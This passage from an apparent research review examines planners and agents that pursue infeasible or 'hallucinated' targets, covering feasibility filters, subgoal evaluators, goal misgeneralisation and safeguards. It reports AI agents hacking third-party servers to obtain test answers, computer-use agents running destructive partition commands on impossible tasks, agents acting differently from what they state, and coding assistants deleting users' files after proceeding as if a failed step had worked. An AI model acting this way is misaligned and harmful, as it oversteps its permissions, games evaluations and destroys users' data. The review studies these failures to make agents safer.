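A planner can also generate many plans without guidance and choose the one with the highest estimated value. This avoids the errors that guidance introduces, but the selection step still favours plans whose value the planner overestimates, including impossible ones. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, therefore score feasibility separately from value. (They abbreviate the method to SAGE, which is also the name of an unrelated subgoal generator.)

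They train two networks on recorded trajectories. The first converts each state into a list of numbers z, and the second, f, predicts the next z from the current one and an action. A plan contains its own sequence of states, so the method can compare each planned state with the one that f predicts. The average difference over the first K steps is the plan's *energy*:

E = (1/K) · Σ ‖f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖

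In the main experiments, K is 10 and the planner generates 50 plans at each decision. It discards the 20% with the highest energy E, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest J − 0.1E, where J is the plan's estimated value. The robot executes one action, and the planner starts again.

Lu and colleagues first checked whether energy detects physical inconsistency. They took real trajectories and shuffled the actions within a short window, so that the actions no longer matched the movements. Energy separated shuffled steps from unshuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 in four groups of tasks. But a generator's mistakes may be subtler than shuffled actions, which can be very different from the correct ones.

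They then added the method to DV, a strong existing planner that generates plans without guidance and ranks them:

| Tasks | DV | DV with energy check |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen-Partial | 90.0 | 96.6 |
| Kitchen-Mixed | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (average of 4) | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Running and hopping robots (average of 9) | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Point in a two-dimensional maze (average of 3) | 161.6 | 163.1 |

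In the kitchen tasks, a simulated robot arm operates objects such as cabinets and a microwave. The gain on Kitchen-Partial removes about two thirds of the gap to a score of 100, but the gain on Kitchen-Mixed is less than one point, and the gain in the two-dimensional mazes isn't statistically significant. Lu and colleagues show pictures in which the check removes wall-crossing plans, but they don't report how often the chosen plans were impossible, so the better scores don't directly measure a reduction in hallucination.

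The choice of planner made a larger difference in the mazes with the four-legged robot. DV scored 81.6 without a feasibility check, while Diffuser with LoMAP scored only 34.2. Correcting impossible plans helps much less if the planner is poor at choosing among possible ones.

The check covers only the first 10 steps, so a plan that enters a wall at step 15 can still have a low energy. The planner checks again after each action, but by then the robot may have started towards a dead end. Lu and colleagues found that checking more steps could reduce performance when K reached 20 or more, because prediction errors build up and a brief impossible segment has less effect on the average.

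The filter also discards a fixed share of plans, however many are bad. If 15 of the 50 plans begin with an impossible movement, at least 5 of them remain among the 40 the planner keeps. The energy penalty may still keep the planner from choosing one of these, but a large overestimate of value can outweigh the penalty. If all 50 begin this way, the planner still chooses one of them.

Where recorded data are missing, the energy can be too low or too high. If the robot never bumped into a certain wall while collecting data, the predictor may apply what it learned on open floor and predict that the robot will pass through the wall, as a learned model might at the edge of Borderworld. The planned and predicted states then agree, so the impossible plan gets a low energy. A possible movement that is missing from the data can get a high energy because the predictor never learned it.

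### Filtering subgoal images for robots

Some robots use image generators to propose subgoals. Given an instruction such as "put the red bell pepper in the bowl", the generator draws what the scene should look like a moment later, and a low-level policy tries to produce that scene. Designers train the generator on large collections of internet images or video before adding robot data, so it may handle objects and rooms that the robot data don't include.

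*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems in such systems. The generator sometimes produces an image that doesn't advance the task, and even a useful image can contain visual flaws that impair the policy.

For the first problem, they train a classifier on the current image, the proposed subgoal image and the instruction. Positive examples come from successful recordings. They create negative examples by substituting the wrong instruction or the wrong subgoal image, or by swapping the current and subgoal images. The robot then generates four to eight subgoals and pursues the one with the highest predicted chance of making progress.

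Judging whether a subgoal makes progress on the instruction is different from judging whether the robot can reach the subgoal. A swapped pair might show a drawer going from open to closed, which is possible but doesn't help with the instruction "open the drawer". An image of the pepper already in the bowl shows plenty of progress but may be too far ahead to be the next subgoal. The negative examples come from real recordings, so the classifier, unlike Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, doesn't train on the generator's own mistakes. For future work, Hatch and colleagues suggest filtering subgoals by what the low-level policy can achieve.

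For the second problem, Hatch and colleagues train the policy and the classifier with different random changes to the current image and the goal image. Robot learning methods commonly vary the cropping, brightness and colour of training images at random, but apply the same changes to both. With different changes, the networks learn to work with a goal image that looks slightly different from the camera's view, as a generated one usually does. The generated images still have the same flaws, but the flaws do less harm.

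They tested both changes on two existing systems. SuSIE generates a single image of the scene 20 steps ahead, while UniPi generates a short video and infers the actions that connect its frames. In simulation, the systems trained in three environments and then attempted sequences of up to five tasks in a fourth, with different colours, object shapes and furniture positions:

| Average number of tasks completed in a row | SuSIE | UniPi |
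|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| With filtering only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| With separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| With both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

Filtering alone barely improved SuSIE. Its policy compares a real camera image with a generated one, so even the best subgoal was hard to use until the policy could tolerate visual flaws. UniPi compares two generated frames, which tend to have similar flaws, so it benefited more from filtering. When Hatch and colleagues combine the two methods, they also train the classifier with the separate image changes, which may make its rankings more accurate.

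SuSIE controlled a real robot arm in four cluttered tabletop scenes with new objects and instructions, and succeeded in 65 of 120 attempts. With both changes, it succeeded in 84 of 120, a 29% relative improvement, although the paper reports 23%.

These results are the best evidence here that a remedy can work in unfamiliar surroundings. But most of the gain for SuSIE came from making the policy more tolerant, and the new scenes involved familiar kinds of task, such as moving an object or opening a drawer. The results don't show that the classifier can recognise a physically impossible subgoal.

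Another way to prepare a low-level model is to train it on the generator's own subgoals. *SAGE* pairs each predicted subgoal with the recorded actions and trains a second network to propose those actions. Hatch and colleagues considered this impractical for images because generated scenes vary too much to match what happened in the recording. The pairing is easier when the generator predicts a single compressed state. However, the recorded actions may not reach the predicted subgoal, and the network learns to propose them anyway, so the planner still needs a separate check.

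### Generating subgoals without comparing values

Many hierarchical agents prefer subgoals with high estimated values, which makes them vulnerable to errors in those estimates. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a line of cells. The goal is T cells to the right, and the agent has to choose between a subgoal k cells to the right and one k cells to the left. Suppose each value estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of σ times the true distance. The probability of choosing the wrong subgoal is

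Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)))

With σ = 0.1, the agent chooses the wrong direction 8% of the time when the goal is 10 times as far away as the subgoal, and 44% of the time when the goal is 100 times as far away. At the longer distance, the values barely help the agent choose.

Diffusion Subgoal Planning (DSP) avoids this comparison. Its generator learns to predict the state that came k steps later in a recording, and guidance steers this prediction towards the final goal. In the line of cells, DSP does better than a value-based agent if its generator proposes the wrong direction less often than the formula predicts. The analysis doesn't guarantee this, because the generator's error rate can also rise with distance or where data are sparse.

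DSP averaged a 61% success rate over 18 simulated tasks, compared with 36% for HIQL, the value-based method it modifies. OTA, which keeps the value estimates but improves them for distant goals, averaged 51%. But in the largest maze for a humanoid robot, OTA succeeded 81% of the time and DSP 66%, so removing value estimates isn't always better than improving them.

The paper also measures how the strength of guidance affects subgoals. The table shows the results for the largest maze with a four-legged robot and for a robot arm that handles several objects:

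| Task and guidance weight | Valid subgoals | Valid and reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 1 | 100.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| Maze, 3 | 100.0% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| Maze, 5 | 98.8% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| Maze, 10 | 96.9% | 40.6% | 27.0% |
| Robot arm, 1 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 35.6% |
| Robot arm, 3 | 96.5% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Robot arm, 5 | 94.5% | 86.6% | 62.6% |
| Robot arm, 10 | 84.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% |

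Stronger guidance always made subgoals harder to reach, but success was highest at an intermediate guidance weight. With weak guidance, the robot reached more of its subgoals, but they contributed less to the task. Minimizing unreachable subgoals would therefore have lowered the success rate.

In the maze, every subgoal was valid at a weight of 3, yet the robot failed to reach 38% of them. The subgoals it missed were likely too distant or too difficult for the low-level policy, and a better generator of valid states wouldn't prevent those failures.

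DSP does not guarantee feasible subgoals. Its authors expect it to perform worse if data are limited or the test goals differ greatly from the recorded behaviour. It also has no value estimates, so it lacks a separate score that could reveal that a subgoal is unreachable.

### Multiplying novelty by reachability

SUN, by contrast, relies on a value estimate. It selects goals for exploration, where an agent wants to visit places it has rarely been. Yang and colleagues score each goal by

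SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n_g

Here n_g is the number of times the agent has visited g, and V(s, g) is the expected discount γ^D for the trip to g. If no policy can reach g, V(s, g) is exactly zero, so the score is also zero, however rarely the agent has visited g.

This guarantee doesn't hold for a learned value. Suppose the estimate for an unreachable goal is 0.01 instead of 0, and the agent has visited that goal only once, in an earlier episode. Its score is 0.01, while a reachable goal with a value of 0.8 and 100 visits scores 0.008, so the agent picks the unreachable one. A tiny error can therefore determine the choice when visit counts differ widely. The value network also has the least data for rarely visited goals.

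In practice, the learned value still helped. In two gridworlds with unreachable areas, the agent chose unreachable goals about one eighth as often as when it considered novelty alone. Most of these mistakes came early in training, before the value estimates had improved.

SUN can also abandon a goal partway. In a predictable environment, V(s, g) should rise as the agent approaches the goal. If the estimate falls below what it was when SUN chose the goal, SUN chooses another. This helps when a random movement has put the goal out of reach. It may not help if the value network fails to account for a wall. The estimate rises as the agent approaches the wall, then stays high while the agent pushes against it, so SUN keeps the goal.

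Like Search on the Replay Buffer, SUN proposes only states that the agent has already visited. The agent can still reach new places by exploring beyond those states, and it keeps learning from the results. The experiments test how well the agent explores an environment while learning there, not whether the learned values work in another one.

### When the building changes

Suppose a robot has learned from recordings of one building. Someone then blocks a corridor and opens a new doorway between two rooms. The robot needs to stop planning through the corridor and start considering the doorway.

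Search on the Replay Buffer would still place waypoints in the corridor and wouldn't connect the two rooms through the doorway. LoMAP would find recorded trajectories through the corridor and pull new plans towards them. The energy check would accept the corridor, since those movements match the recordings, but whether it accepted the doorway would depend on how the predictor extrapolates. DSP would generate the states that used to come next. SUN would start with the same outdated values but could correct them as the robot explored.

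| Remedy | What it takes as evidence that a target or plan is possible | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the Replay Buffer | The agent has visited the states | New houses, using observations from them |
| LoMAP | Similar trajectories appear in the recordings | The environments that supplied the data |
| Energy check | The first steps match recorded movements | The environments that supplied the data |
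| GHIL-Glue | The image looks like progress in recorded tasks | New simulated and real scenes |
| DSP | Similar states followed in the recordings | The environments that supplied the data |
| SUN | The learned value is high | Environments in which it was still learning |

More training on the old recordings wouldn't solve this. In the two-dimensional mazes, the state has only four numbers, which give the agent's position and velocity but not where the walls are. A blocked corridor therefore looks the same as an open one at the start of an episode.

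GHIL-Glue's networks receive an image of the current scene, and Zhao and colleagues' evaluator receives the current floor layout. These inputs can reveal a blocked route, although the networks still have to interpret them correctly. If the blockage is out of view, the robot has to look for it or collect new data in the building.

Remedies that rank options have another weakness in such cases, because they always accept at least one option, even if all are poor. GHIL-Glue pursues the best of its four to eight images, and the energy check keeps 80% of the plans. A robot could instead stop and look around whenever every plan's energy exceeded a fixed limit. But the designer would have to set that limit using familiar environments, and the same energy may indicate a different risk in a new one.

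## What hallucinated targets mean for safety

A robot that plans to go through a blocked corridor may lose only a few minutes, but the same mistake is dangerous if the way to the corridor leads past an open stairwell. Zhao and colleagues give safety as one reason to study hallucinated targets, but they did not measure how often an agent stepped into lava while trying to reach an impossible cell.

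### Three routes to harm

An agent can come to harm while pursuing a target it can't reach. If the target is a free cell sealed off by lava, the policy still outputs moves towards it, even though the agent has never completed such a trip. Some of those moves may lead into the lava. If each move has a 5% chance of doing so, an eight-move attempt ends in lava about 34% of the time.

An agent can also be harmed if it wrongly rejects a safe target and chooses a riskier one. Zhao's examples of riskier options are hallucinated targets, but a real target can be dangerous too. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects a wide corridor, and the only other route is six moves along a slippery ledge, with a 2% chance of falling on each move. The agent then has about an 11% chance of falling, even though its new target is reachable.

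A target can be both reachable and harmful. The simplest example is a lava cell next to the agent, which a perfect evaluator gives a feasibility of 1. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a more serious example, a security incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked third-party servers to get the answers to a test. Getting the answers was possible and would have raised the agents' scores, so checks for reachability and usefulness would not have ruled it out.

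### What a safety constraint would need

The evaluator's estimates reflect some dangers. A 20% chance of stepping on lava on the way, for example, limits a target's feasibility to 80%, but that still easily passes a check meant to exclude impossible targets. Hazards that don't end the episode don't affect the estimate unless they delay the agent. A robot can knock over a vase on its way to the door and still reach the door.

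The reward doesn't solve this either. In the gridworlds, an agent that steps on lava loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned. With a discount of 0.99, a 10% chance of losing that reward lowers the expected return about as much as a detour of 10.5 moves, so an agent that maximises return will accept a 10% risk of lava to avoid an 11-move detour.

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim define a set of safe states separately from the goal and require the goal to lie inside it. When an action lasts several steps, their validity test covers every state along the way, including the last. Their theory takes the safe set as given, but in practice a designer has to define it, for example by deciding which objects the robot must not touch.

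A planner would also need to estimate the probability K that the agent enters an unsafe state within τ moves while heading for target g. An agent could learn this from recorded moves, much as the evaluator learns distances. After a move from s to s′, the update would be:

- K(s, g, τ) ← 1 if s′ is unsafe
- K(s, g, τ) ← 0 if s′ is safe and belongs to g
- K(s, g, τ) ← K(s′, g, τ − 1) otherwise, with K = 0 when no moves remain

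The test for danger has to come first, or a lava cell chosen as a target would count as a safe arrival. The planner would then reject every target with K above a fixed limit, however valuable it seemed. This would also rule out dangerous attempts at unreachable targets, because K covers the whole attempt whether or not the agent arrives.

Learning K requires examples of harm, which are easy to collect on a simulated floor but not with a real robot. The estimates, like the evaluator's, could also be wrong on unfamiliar floors. The limit has to cover whatever the agent does after rejecting a target, including any random exploration.

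### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

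"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability failures, in which an agent does nothing sensible in the new environment. The paper argues that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

Zhao's thesis claims that goal misgeneralisation overlaps considerably with hallucinated targets, and that reducing hallucinations directly reduces it. Zhao also argues that better feasibility estimates reduce both capability and goal failures. They reduce capability failures because judging whether a target is reachable is itself a capability, and goal failures because rejecting bad targets keeps the agent from pursuing them.

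This is too broad, because a hallucinated subgoal can serve the right final goal. An agent may head for a sealed-off cell because it looks like a shortcut to the treasure its designer wanted it to reach. The agent is wrong only about which moves are possible. Langosco and colleagues link capabilities to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward, so this is a capability failure. The CoinRun agents instead pursue the wrong goal, the end of the level. A perfect evaluator would accept that target because it is reachable.

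The formal definitions are more compatible with Zhao's view. Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's behaviour in the new environment is explained by pursuit of some reward function, drawn from a wide range, and by a policy that nobody optimised for anything. If the agent earns little reward and the first explanation fits its trajectories better on average, they count this as goal misgeneralisation. An agent that walks purposefully to a different sealed-off cell on every floor could meet this definition, since "get close to that cell" may explain each walk.

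*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, uses a stricter definition, which requires a single alternative reward to explain the agent's behaviour in both the training and test environments. "Run to the right" explains the behaviour of the CoinRun agents, but no single reward explains hallucinated subgoals that change from floor to floor. Zhao's claim is therefore plausible for individual subgoals but not for the agent's final goal.

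The difference between capability failures and goal misgeneralisation affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment reduces capability failures but can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An evaluator that rejects impossible subgoals could have the same effect. An agent that has wrongly learned to run to the end of the level would get there more reliably with one.

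### Does chasing the impossible only waste time?

An agent that chases an unreachable target often does little harm beyond wasting time. If every step is reversible, no hazard is near and there is time to spare, the agent can give up and choose another target.

OSWorld-Pro shows how much effort this can waste. It contains 305 desktop computer tasks, which a language model divided into subgoals and people then corrected. Some subgoals turned out to be infeasible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist, and Wang and colleagues kept them to see how agents would respond. The table shows the average number of steps that agents spent on each subgoal:

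| Model | Completed | Feasible but not completed | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 5.3 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Most of these models persisted longer with infeasible subgoals than with feasible ones they failed to complete. The figures count steps but don't show whether any step did damage.

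The objection fails when a wasted step can't be undone. In SwordShieldMonster, an agent that reaches the monster without both items loses the episode, even if it was only passing through on its way to an imaginary cell. Giving up on that cell after eight moves doesn't help if the third move ended the episode. Robots face the same problem. Soh and Lim note that invalid actions can cause damage when a robot carries them out in the physical world.

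*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports such damage by language-model agents that control a computer. The researchers asked agents to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, an area of disk used as extra memory, on a machine with far too little space. When the graphical tools failed, agents turned to terminal commands that edit the disk's partitions. This sometimes corrupted the partition table so badly that the machine could no longer start, though it was a virtual machine, so nobody lost anything.

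This was one of 30 contradictory or infeasible tasks that the researchers gave to nine models. On average, the agents set out to pursue the goal in 87.4% of cases and fully carried out the undesired actions in 28.9%. Nearly half of the tasks were impossible to complete, which partly explains the difference. Other impossible tasks were less dangerous. In one, agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube looking for a video uploaded 46 years ago.

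Some of the contradictory tasks were possible but harmful. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them. A reachability check wouldn't stop the agent from doing this.

The rates don't measure how often such failures occur in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably triggered the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The goals came from a user rather than the agent's own generator, so the experiment shows what agents do once they accept an impossible goal, but not how often they invent one.

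### Robots that act as if a grasp had succeeded

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure in robots whose models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Sometimes the gripper closes before it reaches an object, but the robot still moves to the destination and opens its gripper there. Lee and colleagues call this *state hallucination* because the robot acts as if something had happened that did not.

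They tested two existing models on simulated pick-and-place tasks, OpenVLA under altered lighting and backgrounds and π0.5 in a range of kitchens. They then retrained both models to reduce the problem:

| Share of attempts | OpenVLA, before → after | π0.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70% → 44% | 40% → 22.9% |
| Gripper closes on empty space | 70% → 44% | 39% → 22.9% |
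| Robot carries nothing towards the destination | 38% → 20% | 7.6% → 3.8% |
| Gripper opens at the destination, holding nothing | 16% → 6% | 1.9% → 0% |
| Task succeeds | 26% → 58% | 41.9% → 54.3% |

The overall rates of 70% and 40% include every grasp that missed the object entirely, and those misses may reflect only poor aim. The third row is better evidence that a robot acted as if a failed grasp had succeeded. By that measure, the problem was common in OpenVLA but fairly rare in π0.5.

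For the retraining, Lee and colleagues split the models' internal activity into separate features. They identified the features most closely associated with failures with hallucination and those most closely associated with successes without it, then trained the models to weaken the first group and strengthen the second. They also tested the method on a real robot arm in 50 attempts across both models. Failures with hallucination fell by 22 percentage points on average, and successes without it rose by 20 points.

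In this failure, the robot is wrong about the present, whereas a hallucinated target is an error about what it can reach in future. The object is still on the table and a robot could go back for it, so the state with the object at its destination is still reachable in Zhao and colleagues' terms. However, the robot won't reach that state by continuing its current sequence. An evaluator that relied on the same false information could approve each remaining step.

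### Recorded harm

There appears to be no public record of a robot injuring anyone or damaging property because its planner chose a hallucinated target. Such a case could be hard to recognise, because an outside observer sees what a robot did but not which subgoal it was pursuing.

Coding agents have destroyed people's files after similar mistakes. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists a July 2025 case in which Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to the entry, the command to create the new folder failed, but the assistant carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. The entry relies on a single news report and describes the harm as alleged. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) also reports that the tool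 irreversibly deleted users' files.

The missing folder resembles a hallucinated target because the assistant based its plan on a place that didn't exist. But the folder wasn't strictly unreachable, since a second attempt might have created it. The mistake was closer to that of a robot that moves as if it were carrying an object it never picked up. Checking that the folder existed before moving the files would have prevented the loss.

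Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common case, the model tried to redirect a setting called HOME, which normally points to the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A reachability check wouldn't have prevented this, because the deletion was possible.

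### Safeguards

An agent could stop or ask for help when its evaluator rejects every proposal, but a single wrong acceptance would prevent this. Suppose none of 12 proposals is reachable and the evaluator wrongly accepts each with 10% probability. If the errors are independent, it accepts at least one 72% of the time, so the agent stops in only 28% of the cases where it should. With three proposals, it would stop 73% of the time, but it would also be more likely to miss a good target when one exists. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

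Agents can also check each subgoal before acting on it. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language agent checks whether a subgoal serves the final goal and is feasible now. If the subgoal is useful but blocked, the agent first works on whatever is missing. If it doesn't serve the final goal, the agent returns to an earlier stage of its plan. This raised success rates by up to 22 percentage points over ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

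If the check can't tell whether a subgoal is feasible, however, the agent tries it and examines any failure afterwards. This is sensible when failure does little harm, but an agent about to do something irreversible should ask first. Liu and colleagues point out that returning to an earlier plan doesn't undo actions already taken. Their method also has no separate safety check, so a subgoal could pass both tests and still be harmful.

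Time limits reduce an agent's exposure to danger. If each move towards an unreachable target has a 5% chance of ending in lava, cutting the limit from eight moves to three reduces the risk from 34% to 14%. Retries need a limit too, because four eight-move attempts raise the risk to 81%. Liu and colleagues limit both retries and revisions to the plan. The right time limit depends on the agent. Minimax M3 needed 21 steps on average for the subgoals it completed, so a limit of ten steps would suit GPT-5.6-Sol far better than Minimax M3.

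People can inspect subgoals if the agent states them in a readable form. Skipper's checkpoints can be shown as pictures of the floor, so a person could reject a lava cell that the evaluator correctly considers reachable. The person would also need to see the agent's current state to recognise a target that is unreachable from it. Neither picture shows the route the agent will take. Agents may also do something other than what they say they will do, as Shayegani and colleagues observed in some of theirs.

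Human inspection is slow. For OSWorld-Pro, annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step. Wang and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. The best overall, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, came close to human performance at recognising when an agent had completed a subgoal. It was much worse at judging feasibility, scoring 61.9 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for people, on a measure that weights feasible and infeasible cases equally. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46.

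More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6-Sol recognize infeasible subgoals. It judged subgoals infeasible in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while people did so in 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is hard to judge because an option that seems to be missing may only be hidden in a submenu.

Some safeguards work even if nobody notices that a plan is impossible. A sandbox, for example, restricts the files and programs an agent can change. According to Sottiaux, the file deletions occurred most often when users had given the agent full access without one. Limits on a robot's force, speed and working area also reduce the damage from both unreachable and harmful targets, though a robot can still do harm within those limits.
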